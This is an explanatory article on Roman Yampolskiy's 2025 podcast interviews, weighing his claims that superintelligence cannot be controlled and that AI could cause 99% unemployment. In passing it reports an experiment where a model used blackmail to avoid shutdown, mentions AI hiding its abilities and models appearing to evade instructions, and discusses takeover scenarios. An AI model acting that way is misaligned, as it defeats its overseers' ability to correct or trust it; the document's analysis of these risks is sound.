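# Roman Yampolskiy's 2025 interviews with Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett

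## Who is Roman Yampolskiy, and what were the two interviews?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. He works on AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, intended or not. He is best known for arguing that people will never be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than all humans in all domains, and so should not build it. In 2025 he made this case on two of the world's most popular podcasts. He appeared in July on The Joe Rogan Experience, hosted by the American comedian Joe Rogan, and in September on The Diary of a CEO, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. He said that disaster was close to certain and that AI could leave almost everyone without work.

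### From poker bots to AI safety

Yampolskiy, who comes from Riga, finished his doctorate in 2008 with a thesis on detecting intruders in computer systems by how they behave. He told Rogan that the practical use was security for online casinos, which wanted to keep out bots, programs that play poker in a person's place. The bots kept improving. He expected them to outplay people at poker and then to compete with them for other things online, and he began to ask what the same problem would look like with far more capable software. (The written record of this conversation is Speak's *#2345*, a machine transcript with so many errors that its exact wording needs checking against the recording. It has "PDO" where Yampolskiy says "p(doom)".)

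Yampolskiy started working on AI safety in about 2012, and at first he meant to solve the problem. He told Rogan that he wanted humanity to have the benefits of superintelligence. But he concluded that every part of the problem he studied was unsolvable. He compared it to a fractal, because looking closer at any part revealed more problems that were also unsolvable.

He had reached this view before ChatGPT was released. In Clearer Thinking's March 2021 podcast interview, *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, he said he had begun with "a lot of belief that it can be done" but had since found that the components of any solution were either known to be impossible or "very likely to be impossible in practice". Four years later, he went slightly further and told Rogan the problem was "unsolvable".

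He is not against AI in general. He told Rogan that he uses it all the time and fully supports tools for specific problems such as cancer and energy. He also hopes such tools will cure aging, according to *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), a profile by his employer, the University of Louisville.

His 2024 book is called *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and each adjective stands for a claim about advanced AI:

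- **Unexplainable:** nobody can give a full account, in terms a person could follow, of how such a system reaches its decisions.
- **Unpredictable:** people may know what goal the system will reach but cannot know the steps it will take, just as Yampolskiy can predict that a chess program will beat him but not which moves it will make.
- **Uncontrollable:** no method will keep a superintelligence, and every successor it builds, under human control for ever.

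The first two claims support the third. According to a University of Louisville profile summarizing Yampolskiy's argument, people would have to explain a system's decisions, predict its reactions and verify its accuracy to control it. The profile says none of these abilities is "firmly established". Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that they are impossible, and he has also published a journal article that lists 50 impossibility results relevant to control.

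### Four terms

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as predicting how proteins fold. Yampolskiy told Rogan that narrow systems fail in ways anyone can foresee, such as a spell checker misspelling a word or a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It can go wrong in many domains at once, so nobody can say in advance what the failure will be. There is no agreed test for it. Yampolskiy said that AGI was two or three years away according to prediction markets and leading people in the top laboratories. He added that a computer scientist from the 1970s who saw the systems of 2025 would say it had already arrived.

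In the Clearer Thinking interview, Yampolskiy defined superintelligence as an entity smarter than all humans in every domain, including chess, driving and science. Speaking to Rogan, he compared humans trying to control a superintelligence to squirrels trying to control people. He said no group of squirrels could work out how to do it, even with more acorns. He also warned that making one machine safe would not be enough, because a superintelligence would build a better one, which would build a better one in turn, and the safety mechanism would have to keep working for each successor.

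The last term, p(doom), is a person's subjective estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give different numbers may also have different time spans or catastrophes in mind. Yampolskiy told Rogan that 30% was standard in the industry and that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, says fifty-fifty. Rogan put Yampolskiy's own figure at 99.9%, and Yampolskiy did not object.

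### Did he coin the term "AI safety"?

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that he coined the term "AI safety". The episode notes, in The Diary Of CEO's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), say he did so in 2010. The University of Louisville also says he "literally coined the term", but gives no date. The Lifeboat Foundation, which gives a yearly prize to people who warn of future dangers, has the most specific account. Its *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* traces the term to a 2011 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, which Yampolskiy presented at a conference in Thessaloniki.

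Only the 2011 date has a named publication to support it. The endorsements add little evidence because they come from his employer, a body honouring him and a programme promoting its guest, and none mentions a search for earlier uses.

The subject itself is certainly older. In 2000 the usual phrase was "friendly AI", which appears in the subject line of a mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (*Re: 'friendly AI' research*, 2000). Two years later he was arguing with Bill Hibbard, whom he quotes in *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002). Hibbard held that "the key to human safety" lay in controlling the values by which superintelligent machines learn. In *SIAI critique*, Hibbard recounts that he also drafted a regulation "for safe AI" at the institute's request.

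None of these is the exact two-word phrase, so none refutes Yampolskiy's claim, but they don't help it much either. "AI" and "safety" are common words, people were discussing the safety of AI a decade before his paper, and somebody may well have put the two together first. In *Alignment and Safety Part One: What Is AI Safety*, a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute gives a different history of how the term caught on. He says researchers adopted it around 2015, partly to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with everyday problems like self-driving car crashes, and he doesn't credit anyone with coining it. Yampolskiy was early, and he put the words in the title of an academic paper when few others were writing on the subject, but it remains unproven that he was the first to use them.

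### The Joe Rogan Experience, July 2025

Rogan's episode 2345 came out on 3 July 2025 and runs for about two and a quarter hours. The New Zealand listing, The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2345* (2025), gives the date as 4 July and misprints the book's title as "Unexplained". Yampolskiy mentions during the interview that it is the 21st of the month, so they probably recorded it in June.

Yampolskiy's 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist whose long interviews have a large following, led to Rogan's invitation. At the end of his own episode, Rogan tells listeners that the Fridman interview frightened him, "which is why we have this one". Yampolskiy was already arguing for an "almost 100% chance" of catastrophe, according to Fridman's introduction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*.

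Rogan was already half persuaded of Yampolskiy's view when the interview began. He opens by saying that people with money in AI tell him it will be good for humanity, but that he finds himself believing people like Yampolskiy instead. About twenty minutes in he asks, "Why are you freaking me out right away?" He is a talkative host and often builds on Yampolskiy's point with a darker one of his own.

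By then they have covered most of the argument about AI: systems that might hide their abilities, the race with China, the influence of stock options on researchers, and why Yampolskiy thinks the control problem can't be solved. When asked how AI would kill everyone, he lists the standard answers (cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, synthetic biology, nanotechnology) but calls them uninteresting, because something far smarter than he is would find a method he can't predict. He then divides the dangers into three kinds. People may lose the meaning that work gave them, which he calls ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for a reason to live. They may all die, or they may survive in a condition so bad that they would rather be dead.

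The middle of the episode wanders from a short discussion of quantum computing to about half an hour on whether the world is a simulation, and then to Sam Altman of OpenAI, IQ tests, life extension, fame, street protests and social media. AI becomes the main subject again when they discuss brain implants. Yampolskiy would consider a narrow, non-surgical device that improved his memory, but he fears that a direct connection to the brain would give hackers, and later AI, access to its pain centres. They then discuss an experiment in which a model used blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and people who fall in love with chatbots. In the last ten minutes Rogan asks what anyone can do. Yampolskiy suggests laws, limits on computing power, pressure on politicians and an agreement among the heads of the AI laboratories. He would also like somebody to offer a large prize for a working method of controlling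 AI.

Rogan does raise objections. He cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses such warnings as fear-mongering, and he hopes a superintelligence might be kind because it would lack human ego and greed. He mostly leaves Yampolskiy's answers unchallenged. The idea he resists longest is that we live in a simulation.

The listing doesn't include an audience figure, so the best indication is the show's rank. According to Dailymotion, Bartlett has more listeners than any other podcast host except Rogan, and he had 50 million in one December.

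### The Diary of a CEO, September 2025

Bartlett's interview appeared on 4 September 2025, lasts about 90 minutes and is much more orderly than Rogan's. Most of the chapter headings in The Diary Of A CEO's notes are questions, and many are ones a sceptical newcomer would ask, such as "Can't We Just Unplug It?" and "Is There a Good Argument Against AI Replacing Humans?"

Bartlett also asks Yampolskiy for predictions for 2027, 2030 and 2045, after some opening minutes on the risk of extinction, Yampolskiy's career and what AI is. Between the predictions is a long passage on employment. Rogan and Yampolskiy discuss lost jobs only briefly, mainly as a loss of meaning, while Bartlett and Yampolskiy return to them several times, for about fifteen minutes in all. The 99% figure comes up in this discussion, and the episode's title begins with the few jobs that will supposedly remain.

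The middle third covers the most likely cause of extinction and how little anyone knows about what happens inside AI models. It also covers Altman and OpenAI, and whether people should protest. Bartlett and Yampolskiy then discuss whether we live in a simulation, living forever and Bitcoin. Towards the end, Bartlett asks more personal questions about what he himself should do differently and whether Yampolskiy is religious. He doesn't ask what the strongest critics say until after the 80-minute mark, and the chapter on it lasts less than 90 seconds.

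The Lifeboat Foundation (2025) credits this episode with more than 11 million views on YouTube alone. The foundation announced its award on 4 December 2025, so the count probably dates from about three months after the episode's release. It leaves out people who only listened and includes people who stopped watching after a minute. On 22 May 2026 the show released a 37-minute cut about jobs, The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026).

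### The simulation argument

Both hosts spent a good part of their interviews on Yampolskiy's belief that the world is a computer simulation, and he told Bartlett that he was "very close to certainty" about it. His argument starts from two technologies, virtual reality that looks real and artificial agents that may be conscious. If both became convincing and cheap, an ordinary person could run billions of simulated worlds, and most minds would live in one of those and not in the original. He promised Rogan that he would one day run a billion simulations of their interview. There would then be one real conversation and a billion copies that feel the same from inside, so anyone who seems to be in it is almost certainly in a copy. Rogan replied that there must be a time before the technology exists, and asked why that time should not be now. Yampolskiy granted that it could be, but thought it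 much less likely, since over billions of years the same thing could have happened many times, and a simulated history would also show the technology being invented. That answers Rogan only if such simulations have already been run. Promising to run them does not mean that any exist, and the copies count only if they are conscious, which Yampolskiy says nobody knows how to test. If AI is about to kill everyone, as he also predicts, he will not be alive to keep the promise, and someone or something else would have to want to run the simulations. He admitted to Rogan that he could not prove the theory by experiment, and that half the people who hear the argument think it is the dumbest in the world.

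## Why does he think disaster is almost certain, and does the argument hold?

Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence forever, and that disaster will follow once control fails. Most of the percentages attributed to him came from his interviewers.

Rogan introduced the 99.9% figure about a minute into their conversation. In Speak's transcript, Yampolskiy replies, "It's another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely." He was treating the figure as a claim about control, and he gave no date.

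Near the end of the interview, Rogan asked about the 0.0001% chance "of getting out of this", which was a thousandth of the 0.1% chance left by Rogan's own earlier figure. Yampolskiy didn't correct him, and said the remainder was "actually me being wrong about my proofs". Bartlett also asked for a probability, but Yampolskiy didn't give one.

Much the same happened in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where Fridman's introduction put Yampolskiy's estimate at "99.99 and many more nines". When Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilization, Yampolskiy asked over what timeframe, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then compared control to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion, and said Fridman was really asking whether people could write the most complex software ever, on the first try, with no bugs for a century or more. *Why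 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, which implies a chance of survival 10,000 times higher than Rogan's last figure does.

### The argument step by step

His case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to make it safe.
2. Nobody can predict what an agent much smarter than people will do.
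3. A safety method has to work on the first superintelligence and on every successor.
4. One failure may kill everyone, which leaves no chance to correct it.
5. So nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely.

He told Rogan that developers can make a system more capable just by adding data and computing power, while hardware, data and algorithms all improve exponentially. He knows of no similar relationship for safety. He said that someone with a billion dollars can't buy a billion dollars' worth of safety, and that safety progress is linear at best. This is his judgement, as he gave no measurements of that progress.

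Yampolskiy uses the squirrels and the chess program, both from the Rogan interview, to illustrate how little people could foresee. He adds that a system can do enormous harm without malice. People who want land for a house destroy the ant colony on it, and an AI might likewise heat or cool the planet to suit its servers. Instructions also leave gaps, because someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't think to rule out killing everyone who has it.

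The most distinctive part of his case is the demand that safety hold through every successor. Engineers can check fixed code, but he told Fridman that they can't guarantee the important properties of a program that keeps rewriting itself and might even store parts of its code elsewhere. A superintelligence could check its successor, but someone would first have to establish that the superintelligence was trustworthy. He also expects AI to throw out the values people give it. Game-playing programs first learned from human games and later did better by playing against themselves, and he thinks a general system will likewise treat all human data as biased and start again from physics. The comparison is weakened by the fact that those programs discarded human moves but kept pursuing the goal their programmers had set, which was to win.

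He argues that a failure in ordinary computer security can be repaired, as when a bank replaces a stolen credit card, but that a failure with AI would be final because nobody can replace humanity.

### One error in a billion

Yampolskiy gave Rogan the example of a system that makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in every billion wrong. He said that in ten minutes, "you are screwed".

The arithmetic is right as far as it goes. Ten minutes contain ten billion decisions, so the expected number of errors is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

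1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

But that is the chance of an error, and Yampolskiy's claim is about the chance of a catastrophe. To get from one to the other, he has to assume that every error is fatal and that no human or machine can catch or reverse it in time. If only one error in a billion were fatal, the same system would make a fatal error once every billion minutes on average, or about once in 1,900 years. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but software errors often come in clusters. If the average rate stays the same, clustering lowers the chance of seeing any error in a given ten minutes, although a cluster may also defeat several safeguards at once.

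He partly answered this when he told Fridman that the damage an AI can do is proportionate to its capability, so a system able to affect all of humanity could make mistakes on that scale. This is a good reason to fear its worst errors more than a spell checker's. But it doesn't show that every error would be that severe, and the example works only if nearly all of them are.

### From no guarantee to almost certain doom

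Yampolskiy told Rogan that he usually reduces his thesis to the claim that nobody can make software guaranteed to be safe. He said other researchers reply that everyone already knows that. They dispute whether anything less than a guarantee means near-certain disaster.

It does if the risk never falls and the wait is long enough. With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of disaster within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ:

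| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |

Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1% could report a p(doom) of 10%, 63% or 99.996%, depending on whether they mean the next 10, 100 or 1,000 years. To reach Rogan's 99.9% within a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 6.7%. Yampolskiy was right to ask Fridman about the timeframe, but "indefinitely" is the horizon that makes his number largest. Listeners who hear 99.9% are likely to think of their own lifetimes.

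The annual risk also needn't stay constant. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2%, even though no year would be guaranteed safe. Yampolskiy would say that the risk will rise, because each successor will be more capable and safety research will fall further behind. He may be right, but then his near-certainty depends mainly on a forecast about how fast safety research will progress relative to capabilities research, rather than on the impossibility of a perfect guarantee.

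Losing control is also different from dying. Yampolskiy acknowledged this when he told Rogan that people could end up like animals in "a very cool zoo", safe and enjoying themselves but no longer in charge. Some people would call that doom, and a p(doom) that includes it isn't a probability of extinction.

He does have reasons to expect worse than a zoo. A superintelligence might see people as a threat, since they could switch it off or build a rival. But when Rogan suggested that it might leave powerless humans alone, Yampolskiy said he couldn't rule that out. If, as he argues, nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do, then he can't be 99.9% sure that it will kill everyone.

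He defends his approach as worst-case analysis, which is standard in cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an attacker will find any weakness, and they design the system accordingly. This is a sensible way to decide whether to build something, and it supports his advice not to build superintelligence without a proven method of control, but it isn't a way to estimate how likely the worst case is.

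Yampolskiy describes his "proofs" more modestly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), as "arguments as well as supporting evidence from multiple domains". He writes that nobody has formally established that control is possible, and that he knows of no rigorous argument that it is. This is a fair challenge to anyone building such a system, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it's impossible. The comparison with perpetual motion has the same weakness. Well-tested laws of thermodynamics forbid perpetual motion machines, but there is no comparable law about controlling intelligent machines.

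Even with a formal proof, he would have trouble justifying a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. He told Fridman that mathematicians have found bugs in theorems accepted for hundreds of years, and that peer review means two people said "whatever, publish it". Given those doubts, he should allow more than a 0.0001% chance of error in his own proof.

### Objections and his answers

Yampolskiy told Rogan that nobody had published anything saying he was wrong, and complained that there was "no engagement". Some researchers have at least published work that points the other way. Yampolskiy himself brought up one such paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in his 2024 interview with Fridman, who asked him where it fell short. The paper, whose co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes writing a specification of what counts as safe and then verifying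 that the AI meets it. Its scale of possible specifications runs from none at all to one that covers everything people might want in every context.

Yampolskiy praised the paper and said he had proposed formal verification himself in 2011. He later concluded that it could reach 99.9% with enough resources, but never 100%. Engineers would have to verify the hardware, the channel through which people give instructions, and the system's model of the world, including what people are feeling. The verifier is also software, so it would need another verifier to check it, and so on without end.

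These are real limits on what anyone can prove, but they count only against a perfect guarantee. Bengio and his co-authors could accept all of them and still think verification would greatly reduce the risk. The important question is how much risk would remain, and Yampolskiy answered by repeating that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually fail.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is close to zero, objects that AI is not a natural phenomenon and that people control its risks because they build it. When Fridman read out LeCun's post making this argument, Yampolskiy replied that it was true of older systems, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. He said developers now grow a model from data and computing power, like an "alien plant", and spend years finding out what it can do. He is right that developers don't choose each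 ability, but they still choose whether to train and release a model, and his own remedies depend on that choice.

Fridman's main objection was that progress is gradual, so less dangerous systems would come before a dangerous one, and people would learn from early accidents and build defences. Yampolskiy answered that nobody can list a model's abilities before training it, and that it may have abilities nobody thinks to test for, just as a stranger might not guess that someone can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head. He also thought small accidents would work like vaccines against alarm. If an AI killed 12 people, the public would see that everyone else had survived and carry on.

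Later events partly support Fridman on that last point. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Ortutay reports that pressure on the industry to slow down has grown after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Warnings have had some effect, though nobody knows whether the last warning would come early enough. Yampolskiy told Fridman that if they disagreed only about whether all this would take years or decades, he could "go with that".

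### Do other experts agree with him?

Yampolskiy told Rogan that surveys of machine-learning experts currently give a p(doom) of 30%. The largest survey gives much lower figures. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put three versions of the question to different groups of researchers in 2023:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
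| Will they do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI do so? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question is closest to Yampolskiy's concern and produced the highest answers, but even its mean is well below 30%. The wide spread of answers implies that about a quarter of that group said 29% or more. His figure is therefore a common minority view among these researchers, though he presented it as the standard one.

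Newer numbers don't support it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still uses the 2023 survey as its expert baseline. People at that event, held at Harvard, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which includes figures from March 2026, puts the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that from AI.

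None of this shows that the researchers are right. Field found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, so Yampolskiy could reasonably give their answers less weight, but then he can't also cite them as support. Even if the risk really were 30%, that would be far below his 99.9%.

His other appeal to authority was a letter signed by "I think, 12,000" computer scientists, which he said described AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The closest match is a May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that over 350 experts and public figures signed it. If this is the letter he meant, his number is more than thirty times too high. He also overstated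 the wording, because the statement groups AI with nuclear war as a priority without saying that the two are equally dangerous. The signatories did include many of the field's leading scientists, so he is right that the worry is respectable.

### His remedies

Yampolskiy's main remedy is to build only narrow AI. But he told Fridman that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already "well beyond narrow AI", so his rule would mean abandoning the general-purpose models on which the leading companies have built their businesses. Legislators would also have to define a boundary between narrow and general AI that researchers haven't agreed on.

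He puts some hope in the self-interest of the people running the laboratories. Many are young billionaires with perhaps forty comfortable years ahead, and he thinks they could agree not to throw those years away. He believes China would slow down too if it didn't feel threatened, partly because so many of its leaders trained as scientists and engineers. He rejects the objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, saying it makes no difference who builds something that nobody can control. That follows if he is right about control, but a laboratory head who thinks control is possible has good reason to care who builds it first.

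A ban would also have to last. If the chance of somebody breaking it were 1% each year, the chance of a breach within a century would be 63%, by the same arithmetic that Yampolskiy's argument relies on. He could fairly answer that people and data centres are easier to police than a superintelligence, and that delay is valuable in itself. But if he accepts a ban that only lowers the risk, he has less reason to dismiss safety research because it only lowers the risk.

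Yampolskiy took the idea of a prize for a working control method from Bitcoin. He infers that Bitcoin is secure because anyone who broke its security could take a trillion dollars, and nobody has. But a theft would prove that Bitcoin's security had failed, whereas no test could show that a safety method will work on every future superintelligence. To judge proposed methods, he suggested relying on a leading journal, peer review and about thirty top experts, which is the kind of human verification he told Fridman not to trust.

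### Can a laboratory stop?

Yampolskiy told Rogan that no chief executive could stop alone. If one decided the research was too dangerous, investors would withdraw their money and replace him, and the company would continue.

A decision announced on 30 November 2026 bears on this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. *Amodei Declares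 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). So a chief executive can slow down for safety, at least briefly, without losing his investors.

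Yampolskiy's claim was about stopping, however, and Anthropic only postponed one training run while continuing to sell its existing models. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An investor could welcome a six-week delay as a sign of careful management and still sell their shares at once if the company gave up its main product.

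Amodei also wants governments to block the training or release of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails. A rule that bound every company would remove much of the competitive pressure Yampolskiy described, and it resembles the joint restraint he asked for. But Amodei expects safety to catch up, which Yampolskiy thinks is impossible.

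## Did he predict 99% unemployment, and is it plausible?

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that the world was heading for 99% unemployment. About twenty seconds later he added that people might keep their jobs for much longer, because employers don't always use the technology available to them. The five years he mentioned were for building machines that could do the work, not for the job losses. By December 2026 AI could do far more paid computer work than when he spoke, but there was almost no sign of job losses on the scale he described.

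### What he told Bartlett

The passage comes ten minutes into the interview, when Bartlett asks for a prediction for 2027. In Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, a machine transcript, Yampolskiy answers that "we're probably looking at AGI", on the word of prediction markets and the heads of the laboratories. Bartlett asks how that would change the world, and the reply runs as follows:

1. AGI would give employers a drop-in employee, meaning software that can take over a job as a new recruit would. That is "free labor, physical and cognitive", worth trillions of dollars.
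2. Hiring people for most jobs would then make no sense, because a $20 subscription or a free model could do what an employee does.
3. Work done on a computer would go first.
4. Humanoid robots are "maybe 5 years behind", so in five years machines could do all the physical labour as well.
5. Unemployment would reach levels nobody has seen: "Not talking about 10% unemployment, which is scary, but 99%."
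6. The only jobs left would be those where the customer prefers a human "for whatever reason".
7. Machines could do everything else, but "It doesn't mean it will be automated in practice."

He illustrates the gap between invention and use with the video phone, which he says was invented in the 1970s but nobody had until the iPhone. He concludes that "we may have a lot more time with jobs", although the capability to replace most people in most occupations "will come very quickly".

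Nearly all of this is about what machines could do, whereas an unemployment rate measures the share of workers who are actually out of work. Yampolskiy would have avoided much confusion by saying that machines could do 99% of the work.

But he also treated mass unemployment as a real prospect. A few minutes later he told Bartlett that retraining was pointless if "all jobs will be automated", and that governments had no programmes for 99% unemployment. He sounded milder near the end of the interview, when he said existing models could replace 60% of jobs but nobody had done it yet. Bartlett asked whether unemployment would gradually rise over the next 20 years. He noted that wars and economic cycles also affect it, then replied "I think so". A gradual rise over 20 years is hard to reconcile with 99% unemployment in five, unless the 99% refers to the share of jobs AI could do.

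Yampolskiy said the minimum wage forces employers to pay some people more than they are worth, and he took this as a sign that those people already contribute too little to earn a wage. But a minimum wage doesn't force employers to hire anyone, so an employer who expects to lose money on a worker can leave the job unfilled.

### Why readers date it to 2030 or 2032

Fortune (2025) reported that joblessness would hit a record in the next five years, and Entrepreneur's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed* gave the same period in its headline. Yampolskiy's wording could mean either 2030, five years from September 2025, or 2032, five years after AGI in 2027. He says that robots are five years "behind" and then that physical labour could go "in 5 years".

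His answer to a later question shows that 2030 is his date for the robots. Bartlett asks what the world will look like in 2030, "5 years from now", and Yampolskiy says there will probably be humanoid robots dexterous enough to compete with people in all domains, "including plumbers". But he gives no employment figure for 2030 or for 2045. Yampolskiy notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts technology will start to change too fast for anyone to follow in 2045.

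### How many people is 99%?

The American labour force had 170.7 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Of these, 163.6 million had jobs and 7.1 million were unemployed, a rate of 4.1%. At 99% unemployment, 1.7 million would have jobs.

The official rate might never reach 99% even if the jobs disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally counts jobless people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, according to its *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Most people would presumably stop looking if there were no jobs to find. If 1.7 million people had jobs and 5 million others kept searching, the rate would be about 75%. The share of adults in work is a better measure of what Yampolskiy has in mind. It was 59.3% in October 2026 and would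 fall to 0.6% with 1.7 million employed.

This quirk already affects the monthly figures. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force.

The best-known rival forecast comes from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Yampolskiy calls the low end of that range, 10%, scary but doesn't dwell on it.

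| Unemployment rate | Unemployed (millions) | Employed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (October 2026) | 7.1 | 163.6 |
| 10% (Amodei, low) | 17.1 | 153.6 |
| 20% (Amodei, high) | 34.1 | 136.5 |
| 99% (Yampolskiy) | 169.0 | 1.7 |

*Calculated for a labour force of 170.7 million.*

Amodei has since wavered. In May 2026 he suggested that automating 90% of a job would let people do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, but in June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

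Job losses well below either man's figures could still do great harm. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein argues in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that a country might cope worse with 8 million displaced workers than with 80 million, because only the larger number would force it to rebuild its economy around them. Based on the October figures, another 8 million unemployed people would raise the unemployment rate to about 9%.

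### A tool or a worker?

Bartlett raised the standard objection that people found new and previously unimaginable careers after the Industrial Revolution. Yampolskiy replied that earlier inventions were tools. A tool might let two workers do the job of ten, and the other eight would find other work. He said AI is a worker, so an employer can give it the new job too. Similarly, he said that fire and the wheel changed the world but couldn't invent anything, whereas AI could take over research and produce the next inventions.

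As an example, he said people first told artists to learn to code, but then AI learned to code. People next suggested prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, until AI became better at that too. He guaranteed that work designing AI agents, the latest suggestion, would be gone "in a year or two".

This is his best argument on employment, because it identifies how AI would have to differ from earlier technology. Klein gives the example of VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, which did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. Cheaper accounting created so much demand that the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years. But somebody still had to decide what to put in the spreadsheet and what the answer meant. If AI could do that too, it could also do the additional accounting. Amodei's idea that people will concentrate on the last 10% of a job likewise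 works only while AI can't do that 10%.

Yann LeCun rejects the distinction between tools and workers. In a reply to Amodei, not Yampolskiy, he wrote that AI is "just another technological revolution" and that technological progress has never caused long-term mass unemployment, according to *Dario Is Wrong* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He told the public to listen to economists instead of AI executives, and named five, including David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson.

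The history supports LeCun's view, but it covers only technologies that left people with something they could do better. The economists he points to are also less reassuring than he is. Autor and a co-author, Neil Thompson, have considered a future in which human expertise loses all its economic value, and Brynjolfsson has found an employment gap among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

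Yampolskiy's argument still depends on AI being able to do every new job at an acceptable price, and on customers accepting AI in those jobs. His account of coding is also too simple. Klein wrote in 2026 that demand for software engineers was booming, even though AI had become so good at programming.

### What economists would say to him

The economists below were writing about AI and work in general or about other people's forecasts, not replying to Yampolskiy. Their arguments still apply to his 99% figure, and one argument starts from an exception he makes himself.

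Yampolskiy accepts that some people will pay for a human to do the work. He told Bartlett that a rich, old-fashioned customer such as Warren Buffett might keep his human accountant, just as some shoppers pay more for goods made by hand in America. He thinks this market is tiny and calls the preference "almost a fetish".

The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that it could be a large part of the economy. He calls it the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services where a human's involvement "is part of the value". His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He draws on the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes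 most products cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on the attention of other people, as the rich already do.

His evidence also includes an experiment in which he and a colleague offered people art prints. Making a print the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had generated it. This shows that buyers care who made a picture, but not that they will pay a human to teach algebra or change a dressing once a machine does it better.

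Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in these relational jobs, about 29% of the labour force. If the sector never grew and every other job vanished, unemployment would be around 71%. That is far below 99%, but it would still be a catastrophe for anyone who lives on wages.

The best case against the essay is in a reply posted under it, evidently by the economist Philip Trammell. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the rich have always spent more on human services, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero because new inventions kept giving people other things to buy. AI would speed up invention, so it might draw spending away from human services even as it made people richer. Imas says only that labour's share of the economy won't fall to zero, and he warns that his argument fits rich countries better than poor ones.

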